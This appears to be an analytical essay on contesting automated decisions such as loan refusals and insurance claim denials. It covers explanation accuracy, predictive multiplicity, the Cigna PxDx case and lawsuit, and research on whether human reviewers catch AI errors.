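For data made up of meaningful recorded facts, Rudin says simple and complex models often perform about equally well, and she calls the usual objection that readable models predict less accurately a myth. COMPAS uses more than 130 items of information, but she reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately. Using fewer inputs also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff enter each of 130 items wrongly 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of records will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73).

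When Rudin's team worked on predicting power failures in New York, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Readable models helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. Rudin suggests that companies keep selling black boxes partly because, if anyone could copy the rule, they could not charge for each prediction.

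Krishna and colleagues take the more common view that complex models are often more accurate. Both claims can be true of different datasets, so Rudin's examples do not show that a particular bank would lose no accuracy by using a readable model. Even a small loss matters at high volume, since one more mistake per 1,000 applications would mean 300 more wrong decisions in 300,000. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this between parties with opposing interests. They also warn that requiring such models may impede innovation.

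Images and free text are the hardest cases for Rudin's proposal. An insurer cannot write a short formula that turns the pixels of a photograph into a repair bill. Rudin accepts that neural networks have a large advantage with images, although she thinks designers can make parts of these networks readable without losing accuracy.

A system could also use one model to turn the photograph or letter into a few stated facts, such as "front bumper cracked", and a readable formula to calculate the payment from them. Rudin's New York team did something similar when it built meaningful features from data that included engineers' free-text repair notes. The model would remain a black box, but the claimant could see what it had recorded and point out, for example, that the headlight was broken too. This would work less well if important information, such as the tone of an interview, were hard to express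 as separate facts.

### A small error rate at high volume

If a bank refuses 300,000 people a year, 3,000 of them will be given a false reason even if its explanations are right 99 per cent of the time. If the main reason were wrong in 10 per cent of cases, the number would be 30,000. The errors may also be spread unevenly. An explainer trained mostly on typical applicants could do worst for people with unusual records, whom the model itself may also be more likely to misjudge.

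The bank can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample, if there is a correct answer to check against. If it checks 300 explanations and finds no errors, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. That still allows for almost 3,000 false explanations. To lower that limit to 300, it would have to check about 3,000 explanations and find no errors. It still wouldn't know which applicants outside the sample had received false explanations.

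The bank can check every counterfactual rather than a sample. Before it sends the letters, software can run the model once on each altered record and check whether the decision changes. At a millisecond per run, all 300,000 would take five minutes. The bank could then correct every false counterfactual, but the applicant still would not know which true ones the bank had left out.

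## Does an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

The loan applicant owes €5,000, not €10,000. She had repaid the rest before she applied, but the bank's record was out of date. Her correct score is 36 − 5 − 10 = 21, so the bank should have approved the loan.

The bank's explanation is faithful, but it doesn't reveal the mistake. The attributions (−10 for late payments, −2 for debt and +2 for income) correctly describe how the formula turned the recorded facts into a score of 16. If the bank tells her only the main reason, she will check her payment history, find two late payments she remembers, and probably give up. The letter would give her no reason to check the debt.

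The attribution for her debt, −1 × (10 − 8) = −2, compares the recorded debt with the average. The number of points she lost because of the wrong entry depends on the gap between her true debt and the recorded one: −1 × (5 − 10) = 5. Her true debt doesn't appear in the first calculation, so the attribution doesn't measure the size of the mistake. If the bank had recorded a debt of 8, the attribution would have been zero, but she would have scored 18 and still lost the loan because of the wrong entry.

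### What counts as a wrong decision

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a bank can be wrong to refuse a loan. A refusal is normatively contestable if the applicant would have repaid, because the bank wants to lend to people who will repay. But the bank can't know who will repay, so it approves anyone whose probability of repaying is above a threshold. A refusal is epistemically contestable if the applicant's true features put her above that threshold.

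The bank should approve an applicant when p(x) > τ, where x is her true features, p(x) is the real probability that people with those features repay, and τ is the threshold. The bank actually checks whether p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate of p and x̃ is the record of her features. A mistake can therefore come from the model or from the record.

Both standards, the bank's aims and its threshold, are the bank's own. Freiesleben and colleagues expect people to settle most disputes by negotiation rather than in court, and a bank should accept a complaint based on standards it is committed to. But these standards don't support a complaint that the threshold is too strict. They also don't support a complaint that the model discriminates, because a discriminatory model can still predict accurately.

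They also define two weaker claims, which concern people with records similar to the applicant's. The table puts the strongest claim first.

| Claim | Meaning in the loan case | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid, and the bank refused her | Relevant facts the system did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true features justify approval at the bank's threshold | Wrong entries in her record; disagreement among equally good models |
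| "Somewhere" contestability | The model decides wrongly about some record close to hers | A counterfactual or an Anchors rule that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| "Somewhere" inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some record close to hers | A LIME result that conflicts with a sound intuition |

Only the top two are grounds for overturning her refusal. Nearly every model gets some cases wrong, so an error on a record similar to hers doesn't show that the decision about her was wrong.

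### Why a strange explanation is not proof

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that when people are given a description of a model, they judge it mostly by intuition, meaning by whether it makes sense to them. They separate inscrutable models, whose rules nobody can follow, from nonintuitive ones, whose rules people can follow without seeing why they should hold. People are good at spotting obviously bad rules by intuition, but they cannot use it to distinguish mistakes from real patterns that nobody expected, and finding such patterns is part of the value of machine learning.

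Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would follow even if the intuition were correct. They trained a decision tree on German credit data and found that it refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382. This conflicts with the intuition that very similar people should get the same decision, and also with the intuition that asking for more money should not help. LIME confirmed the second conflict by giving the size of the loan a positive weight. (The tree was a poor one, with an accuracy of 68 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for a much simpler tree.)

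The applicant would not have found proof of a mistake, though she might well think she had. One of the paper's counterexamples shows why. Suppose the only feature is a rating between 0 and 1 that equals the true probability of repaying, and the bank wants to approve people whose probability is at least 0.5. The model wrongly estimates the probability as twice the rating for ratings below 0.5, and as 2 minus twice the rating for ratings above that.

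An applicant with a rating of 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40, so the bank refuses her. The bank then tells her, truthfully, that it would have approved her with a rating of 0.26, because the estimate would have been 0.52. She objects that 0.20 and 0.26 are too close to justify different decisions, and she is right, since both are well below 0.5. But the error is in the approval at 0.26. The bank was right to refuse her, because her probability of repaying is 20 per cent.

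In another counterexample, the model's estimate wrongly falls as the rating rises from 0.5 to 0.7, but the model still correctly approves everyone in that range. A LIME explanation can therefore reveal a real fault that has caused no wrong decisions nearby.

These results concern whether the evidence is enough to overturn a decision, which is a high standard. Huang and Grote require only a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, and a conflict with intuition might sometimes meet this lower standard. If two people deserve the same decision and get different ones, one of the decisions must be wrong. But any model with a threshold gives different decisions to some people who are almost identical. If this were always enough for a review, most people who narrowly missed the threshold could demand one.

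The loan applicant can't even point to a conflict, because fewer late payments, less debt or more income would each have raised her score, as she would expect. The refusal is wrong even though the explanation for it is faithful and sensible.

### Wrong entries in the record

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify overturning a decision. The simplest is proof that the record is wrong. The applicant shows that her true debt is 5, the bank reruns the model with that figure, and the decision changes. This argument assumes that the model decides correctly from correct inputs, but the bank can hardly dispute that without questioning the model it uses for everyone.

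To make this argument, the loan applicant needs her stored data, which EU law already entitles her to see, and a way to find out whether correcting it would change the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues propose meeting the second need with what-if access, a right to submit a limited number of altered inputs to the system and see the results. She could calculate the result herself from the loan formula, but if the system were a black box, she would need to enter a debt of 5 to see the refusal change to an approval.

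Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that an explanation would often help someone find an error in the data behind a decision. People have a right to correct their data, but an organisation may hold tens of thousands of items about them, and someone who doesn't know which ones mattered has to check them all. A counterfactual explanation narrows the search. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of her low income, she knows to check whether it has her income right.

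Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell acknowledge that whether an explanation affects the outcome of a challenge depends on how the organisation handles the challenge. If an employee decides the case afresh and ignores the system, an explanation of the old decision has no effect on the new one. An explanation is more useful if the employee considers the system's assessment, or if the system decides again, because the applicant can then point to a wrong input or a faulty inference.

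Huang and Grote doubt that the applicant will receive the right counterfactual. Their example is Aisha, whose mortgage application fails because the bank has the wrong figure for her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her what ratio would have been low enough, she can see that her actual ratio is already below it. But such errors are more or less random, and the bank might just as easily tell her about a different factor. They conclude that it is easier and better to show people their records and ask whether the entries are correct. They say this would guarantee that any error is found. That seems too optimistic, because people overlook mistakes and may not know the correct figure themselves.

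The objection is much weaker if the bank provides every counterfactual that changes a single feature. If one wrong entry caused the refusal, correcting it would reverse the decision, so that entry must be on the list. The loan applicant would learn that the bank would have approved her with an income of at least 40, a debt of at most 6 or no more than one late payment. She owes 5, so she would see the mistake. Such a list takes little computing, but it could be long for a model with hundreds of features, and it would miss cases in which two small errors together caused the refusal. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell are therefore right that counterfactuals can guide a search through a very large file, but for a short record, showing her the entries is simpler.

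### When equally good models disagree

A decision can also be wrong because of the model. Training a model involves both deliberate choices and arbitrary ones, such as the random numbers that the software starts from. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give the same person different decisions. This is called predictive multiplicity, and a collection of such models is called a Rashomon set. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing the whole set is generally infeasible, except for simple models such as small decision trees, so a bank would usually have to train a sample of models.

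Suppose the bank trains ten equally good models, and three approve an applicant while seven refuse her. If approval is the correct decision, seven of the ten are wrong about her. If refusal is correct, three are wrong. Nobody knows which it is, but at least three in ten are wrong either way. Freiesleben and colleagues use this to estimate a lower bound on the chance of error:

min(3/10, 7/10) = 0.3

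The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Her recorded features are correct.
- The ten models are a random sample of those that the bank's training process could have produced, and nobody selected them with her case in mind.
- The bank has no good reason to think that the model it used is better than the others.

Ten is also a small sample. If three of the ten approve her, the share in the whole set could plausibly be from about 7 to 65 per cent. If 60 of 200 do, the range narrows to about 24 to 37 per cent.

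The 0.3 is the minimum chance that a model drawn at random from the set will get her case wrong, in either direction, not the chance that her refusal was wrong. If she is a bad risk, the three models that approve her are wrong and her refusal was correct. The bound would also be 0.3 if seven models approved her and three refused, although her complaint would then look much stronger. She should ask how many of the models approved her, because the bound doesn't show which decision most of them reached.

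Even so, disagreement is a good reason to doubt that the bank's data can settle her case. Freiesleben and colleagues describe two ways it can arise. All the models may put her close to the threshold, so that small differences decide the result. Or their estimates may be far apart, which suggests that the models have learned too little about people like her. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), earlier research found that disagreement is greatest near the threshold and disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

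Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, use the same calculation and call the result a conflict ratio. They tested how much the estimate depends on giving the models different training records. The first experiment used artificial data in which half the cases were toss-ups, so the correct ratio for those cases was 0.5. Training 10,000 decision trees on the same records missed much of the disagreement, but training 200, each on a different random selection from those records, came close to the correct ratio. In a test with 253 trees on American employment data, disagreement was also lowest when every tree learned from the same records.

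A bank could therefore make its decisions look more certain than they are by changing only the random numbers and not the training records. It could also make them look less certain than they are by counting less accurate models as equally good. Frohnapfel and colleagues included models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, which was about 78 per cent accurate on the employment data. An applicant might reasonably complain that an equally good model would have approved her, but her complaint is much weaker if that model is right only 68 per cent of the time.

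Models that refuse the same applicant may do so for different reasons. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) examines models that reach the same decision on the same input but appear to rely on different features, though it cautions that different attributions do not prove that the models rely on different features. Explanations of the seven models that refuse the applicant might therefore give her several different main reasons, each faithful to its own model.

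It is also unclear how much this disagreement matters when a person makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) observes that the research generally shows differences between models' outputs, not between the decisions people make after seeing them. It describes a field experiment in college admissions that randomly showed reviewers scores from one of two equally accurate models. In a fully automated system, the output is the decision, so no reviewer can protect an applicant from an arbitrary choice of model.

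Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend giving organisations that use a system a way to measure the conflict in each case. They could then judge whether the system's output is reliable enough for that person, and involve a human if it isn't. This seems a better use of predictive multiplicity than overturning decisions outright. The three approvals are a good reason for someone to review the application, but they do not show that the applicant will repay.

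### Facts the system did not consider

Now suppose the bank's record was right and the applicant did owe €10,000, but she missed both payments while in hospital. No correction to her record would help. She has what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, meaning facts the system did not consider and that would reverse the decision if it did.

Suppose, for illustration, that the bank lends to people with at least a 90 per cent chance of repaying. Among all applicants with features like hers, 86 per cent repay, but among those who missed payments only because they were in hospital, 95 per cent do. The refusal was right given what the bank knew, but wrong given that she missed payments only because she was in hospital.

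Freiesleben and colleagues argue from the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap discussed this principle of total evidence in 1947. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a system makes the best possible use of its information, giving it more facts will never increase the expected number of wrong decisions. The result is about averages, so an extra fact may still mislead the bank about a particular person. It also assumes that the bank learns the extra facts about everyone. In practice, applicants will mention facts that help them, such as a hospital stay, and withhold ones that hurt them, such as gambling debts, so the bank has to allow for what they leave out.

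More seriously, the bank probably has no figure like the 95 per cent. Its model has no input for hospital stays, and there may have been too few such cases to learn from. The applicant therefore has to argue that her illness makes the late payments a poor guide to her future behaviour, and somebody at the bank has to decide whether she is right. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation. They think the bank should be most willing to listen when the model predicts poorly or its prediction for that person is especially uncertain.

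Some loan refusals are wrong even though no evidence available at the time could have shown it. One example is an applicant who showed every sign of being a bad risk but would later have won the lottery and repaid the loan.

Explanations are more useful here than they were for finding the wrong debt figure. If the bank tells the applicant that late payments were the main reason, she knows to mention the hospital stay. Huang and Grote describe a similar case. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns from a counterfactual explanation that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan, and he can infer that the model associates a vegan diet with a lack of iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which people tend to have too much iron, so that pattern does not apply to him.

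Huang and Grote point out that Yaojun needs to know a lot about nutrition and his illness to make that argument. Even then, the argument may not show that the prediction is wrong. Thalassaemia itself often causes anaemia and tiredness, so he could be at high risk for a reason unrelated to his diet.

### When a counterfactual is enough

Freiesleben and colleagues set discrimination aside, but counterfactuals provide stronger evidence for it than for any other ground for contesting a decision. Huang and Grote give the example of an applicant who learns that he would have been offered an interview if he had been white. That may be enough by itself to demand that the employer revoke the decision, however accurate the model is. It does not prove that the model discriminates against a whole group, but he can contest his own rejection without proving that.

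Kyle Behm failed a personality test after a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. A counterfactual could have told him that a better test result would have got him the interview. To show that the decision was wrong, he would still have had to show that his illness caused the low result and was irrelevant to the job. He had reports from earlier jobs showing that his illness had not affected his work, but another applicant with the same result and the same counterfactual might have had no such reports.

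The applicant also has to receive the counterfactual that reveals the discrimination. A model might still reject a Black woman if only her race were changed to white or only her sex to male, but accept her if both were changed. Checking each characteristic separately would miss this. With three characteristics that an employer is not allowed to consider, there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023, even if each characteristic has only one alternative value. If the model has no entry for race but uses postcodes that correlate with it, a counterfactual cannot change race directly.

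Huang and Grote reject the idea that only the smallest change that would have altered the decision should count. A rejected applicant might have got the job with one more year's experience, and he might also have got it if he had been white. The employer may regard the extra year as the smaller change, but the applicant still has grounds to complain if being white would have got him the job. Huang and Grote also reject a proposal by the philosophers Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh that decision-makers should give whichever explanation best conveys why they made the decision. An applicant's race can make the difference without being the main reason for the rejection.

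### Letting people test their own counterfactuals

Huang and Grote would let people choose their own counterfactuals, since no procedure can pick the right one for everyone. An affected person could run several altered versions of her record through the model and see the resulting decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues propose similar what-if access, but Huang and Grote's version is mainly for testing suspicions rather than confirming corrections. Behm could have tried a better test result, then a different race. The employer could not have dismissed his complaint by telling him only that a doctorate would have got him the job, which would have been true but useless to him.

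The number of tests has to be limited. With enough queries, someone could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from its answers. People who understand a model can also adjust their applications to suit it, and Huang and Grote worry that already privileged people will find this easiest. Huang and Grote leave open how many tests to allow, but suggest weighing privacy against what is at stake for the person.

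A limited number of queries doesn't help much if people don't know what to ask. They could start with their most plausible suspicion, or spread their queries across different kinds of features. Huang and Grote would also publish a summary of the features that matter most on average and provide caseworkers who know the model and remember earlier complaints. They concede that this makes counterfactuals much less appealing as a cheap solution. The loan applicant, at least, could manage without a caseworker if the bank first showed her the stored entries. She would recognise the wrong debt and need only one query to confirm that it affected the decision.

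### What each kind of evidence costs

Some kinds of evidence cost far more than others. The figures below are again based on one cent for an automatic letter, a millisecond for each run of a model and €40 an hour for a caseworker.

| Evidence | Work in each case | Rough cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Stored features | Software prints them in the letter | 1 cent |
| What-if access | The model runs on 20 altered records | 0.02 seconds of computing |
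| Predictive multiplicity | 200 models run on her record | 0.2 seconds of computing, plus a share of the cost of training the models |
| Overruling evidence | An employee reads and judges the new facts | Half an hour, or €20 |

Showing people their data is so cheap that a bank could do it with every refusal. Correcting the data costs more because someone may have to check the applicant's proof, but five minutes spent checking a statement from her lender would cost only about €3.30.

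Running 200 models on each of 100,000 refusals a day would take one machine about five and a half hours. If each model takes ten minutes to train, training all 200 takes about 33 hours, and the bank has to repeat this whenever it updates its system. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that each model would also have to meet strict standards of fairness and accountability, which computing power alone cannot ensure.

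Decision-makers may object that showing people their data and letting them query the model would expose trade secrets, and that responding to every new piece of information would cost too much. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest may be meaningless without such evidence, and that an organisation unable to support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision. The cost objection is weak for stored data or a few queries. It is much stronger for overruling evidence, because software cannot look up what a hospital stay implies about a borrower. If one in 100 of the bank's refused applicants sent in new facts, judging them would take 500 hours a day, or more than 60 full-time employees.

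## Can human reviewers keep up?

Software can test a corrected debt figure in milliseconds, but a person has to read about an applicant's hospital stay and decide what it means. Laws and company policies often promise that a person will do this. Meaningful human review requires a person with the information, time and authority to change the decision. The American health insurer Cigna had a doctor sign every refusal that one of its systems produced, but the doctors spent about a second on each, according to the company's internal records.

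### The Cigna refusals

In the autumn of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test for persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The denial letter carried the signature of a medical director, one of the doctors Cigna employs to review claims.

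ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two news organisations, investigated the refusal in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). They saw company records of the same medical director refusing about 60,000 claims in one month. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna's doctors used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". A Cigna team drew up a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses for which the company would cover them. Software compares the codes on each bill with the list, pays if they match and marks the claim for refusal if they don't. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

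This rule is even simpler than the loan formula. Software could faithfully explain almost any PxDx refusal, at no noticeable cost, by printing "We pay for this test only for certain diagnoses, and the one on your bill is not among them." But van Terheyden's grounds for complaint were in his medical file, which the software did not consider, so he needed someone to read the file.

He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. That was a specific reason from a human reviewer, but a poor one, since he could hardly have documented a deficiency without a test. He then took the case to an independent reviewer, who found the test had been necessary because he was at risk of fractures. Cigna paid in late June 2022, seven months after the test.

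One Cigna document estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. Former executives said the company wanted the system because refusing a claim in the usual way, with reviews by a nurse and then a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars. That often made it cheaper to pay a small bill without question.

PxDx removed most of that cost. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. Until then, it had paid every claim for the test without review. Its officials expected about 17,800 new refusals a year and a saving of $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Cigna would have lost money on these refusals if each had cost a few hundred dollars to process. So besides speeding up existing refusals, PxDx made it profitable to refuse claims that the company would otherwise have paid.

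### Cigna's response

Cigna (2023) called the press coverage a misrepresentation. It said PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and that nobody loses care because of it, since the review happens after treatment. Refusals through PxDx make up less than 1 per cent of its claims, and most of these patients pay nothing extra, because doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them for the refused amount. Cigna adds on its website that the software automatically approves 94 per cent of the claims it checks. If that was also the rate in early 2022, the 300,000 refusals came from about five million claims.

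These figures measure how often PxDx refuses claims, but nobody has published how often it is wrong to do so. Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that it identified claims the company had a right to refuse, including some for care that could harm patients. Cigna may have had that right in most cases.

Cigna also points out that a doctor can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code and have it paid automatically. This is in effect a counterfactual explanation, and it works well if the clinic entered the wrong code. But if the code was right and the patient needed the test for a reason missing from the list, the doctor could only get the claim paid by misreporting the diagnosis.

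The company insists that PxDx is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm, and Cigna (2025) again denied in court that it is an algorithm. A fixed procedure for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary computing sense, although Cigna is right that PxDx involves no machine learning. The label matters little to patients. Elizabeth Edwards of the National Health Law Program says in Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* (2025) that very simple algorithms and rules engines cause much of the harm in this area.

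### *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

In July 2023, members of Cigna health plans sued the company in federal court in California. They alleged that their plans promised a decision by a medical director and that Cigna had left the decision to software. Cigna answered that its medical directors did decide, because they approved the refusals.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that answer. He held that Cigna could not reasonably read the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also allows only a competent doctor or other licensed health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The judge found that a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could not even oversee the algorithm. At this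 stage of a case, a judge must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that Cigna's doctors worked this way.

The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, however, because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, also lost their claims about PxDx. Cigna gave evidence that it sends a separate letter with every PxDx refusal and had sent them none, and they offered no evidence to the contrary. A patient who wants to challenge the system must first be able to show that it handled her claim.

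In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its medical directors look at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a refusal, and that its letters give specific reasons and explain how to appeal. Even on this account, the directors do not appear to read the patient's file at the first stage. Cigna says the directors can and do reverse refusals on appeal when they receive evidence that the care was necessary.

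The case is still far from a verdict. Another plaintiff dropped out in August 2026, leaving two (*Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas*, 2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October plan members asked a federal court in California, apparently in this case, to let them sue on behalf of three million people. They said a class action was the only realistic way to handle the case. Under the timetable both sides proposed, they would argue over this request until March 2027, four years after the ProPublica article.

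### How many reviewers would it take?

One person spending 1.2 seconds on each refusal could sign 300,000 in 100 hours. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would have time to open the file, read the doctor's notes and check them against the policy, but reviewing all 300,000 would take 50,000 hours. The table is based on a full-time reviewer working 320 hours in two months.

| Time per refusal | Total hours | Full-time reviewers for two months |
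|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.3 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 16 |
| 10 minutes | 50,000 | 156 |
| 30 minutes | 150,000 | 469 |

The medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would have taken her about ten years of full-time work.

Muney told ProPublica that manually reviewing every refusal would be an "administrative hassle" and would require hiring many more medical directors. He was right about the hiring, but the expense depends on what the review involves. If a reviewing doctor costs $150 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $25. Reviewing the 17,800 nerve tests would then cost $445,000 a year, less than a fifth of the saving Cigna expected. A short review of each nerve test file might therefore have been affordable, even though the traditional process was not.

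Reviewing only the refusals that people appeal takes far fewer staff. If 5 per cent of 300,000 people appealed, eight reviewers could spend ten minutes on each case, but Cigna would need 78 reviewers if half appealed. A small appeals department can therefore keep up only as long as most people accept the refusal or give up.

### Do explanations help reviewers catch mistakes?

Explanations might make up for some of the missing time by showing a reviewer where to look. To test this, researchers give people AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and count how often they accept the wrong advice, an error called over-reliance.

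Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, studied how people use AI help when they are in a hurry. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens, using a list of symptoms and a set of treatment rules. One group had no AI help, a second saw a recommendation and a short explanation before answering, a third saw them only after giving their own answer, and a fourth got a random mixture. The explanation named an intermediate symptom that led to the recommended medicine, so participants could check it against the rules.

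In an experiment with 316 people, some worked against a countdown for 20 minutes and others had no time pressure. Under the countdown, people who saw the recommendation first answered faster and over-relied on it more often than people in the other conditions. This difference did not appear without the countdown. Every recommendation came with an explanation, so the experiment can't isolate the explanation's effect, but hurried people still accepted wrong answers when they had an explanation in front of them.

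In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the countdown on and off every five minutes. Once people had worked under time pressure, they behaved much the same after it was removed. If professional reviewers react the same way, giving them extra time for a few difficult cases may not slow them down.

People who over-relied on the AI in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. In an exploratory analysis, the group that relied on it more carefully did better with the AI's help than either people without help or the AI alone, while the other group did not. A decision-maker could use a similar test to choose reviewers, although performance on puzzles about aliens may not predict how carefully a doctor reviews a claim.

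Other experiments test the effect of explanations separately from that of the advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

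Professionals have similar difficulties. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without help, they were right 73 per cent of the time. A good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations, and the difference between those two results could be due to chance. The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, which could reveal that it was relying on irrelevant areas, but they did not reliably protect the clinicians from its mistakes.

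Training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each physician had 75 minutes for six cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group's average diagnostic score was about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent in the other group. The trial was small, but these physicians had far more time per case than a Cigna medical director.

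In some experiments, explanations have helped. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which a total of 731 people had to find the right exit from a maze with an AI's advice. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice much easier to check, people who saw the explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw only the advice. In easy mazes, where people could check the answer without help, the explanation made little difference. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that an explanation helps if it lowers the effort enough.

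Changing when people see the advice can also help. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for instance by having them answer on their own first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation. But participants liked them least, and anyone paid per case would have another reason to dislike them.

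*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives a plausible account of these mixed results, arguing that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. A highlighted path through a maze does this, because anyone can see whether it runs into a wall. People usually can't verify an answer from an attribution. For example, "Late payments: −10" describes the model's calculation, but a loan officer can't tell from it whether the applicant will repay.

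The same distinction applies to PxDx. A medical director can see in a second or two that a diagnosis code is not on the list, so the explanation makes it easy to verify that the software followed the rule. But it doesn't help the director decide any faster whether the patient needed the test. A summary of the relevant passages in the patient's file might help more, if it was accurate and included the facts in the patient's favour.

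More review does not always mean fewer errors. Suppose that 5 per cent of 300,000 refusals are wrong, and that reviewers catch half of the wrong ones but also reverse 5 per cent of the correct ones. They would correct 7,500 mistakes and make 14,250 new ones. This might still be worthwhile, since an insurer can absorb a $350 loss more easily than most patients can, but judged by accuracy alone, the reviewers would have made the system worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an analysis of 106 experiments, similarly found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, particularly when the task was to make a decision.

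### Green's criticism of human oversight

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks this kind of evidence undermines laws that require human oversight. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule an algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Worse, he argues, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and software companies shift the blame to the front-line employee who failed to notice a mistake.

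Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review the justification and approve or reject it. For a system like PxDx, the evidence might come from a test that gives reviewers some refusals known to be wrong, as the physicians in Pakistan were given wrong diagnoses.

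Several scholars share Green's doubts but want to repair human oversight. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. He proposes designing institutions around that assumption, for example by having overseers decide collectively, limiting their terms and allowing legal challenges to their decisions. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers may want a person involved for reasons other than accuracy, such as treating people with dignity or making someone responsible. They want lawmakers to state what the person is there to do and to provide the conditions for doing it.

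The Cigna case supports both Green and his critics. A doctor's signature made each refusal look like a medical judgement, and Cigna relied on those signatures in its defence, much as Green would predict. But the claims that survived in court depend on the health plans' promise that a doctor would decide, and on a similar requirement in California law. Without either, the plaintiffs would have had a much weaker case against the 1.2-second reviews. Even when reviewers have too many cases to follow such a rule, it can still give people grounds to challenge the volume.

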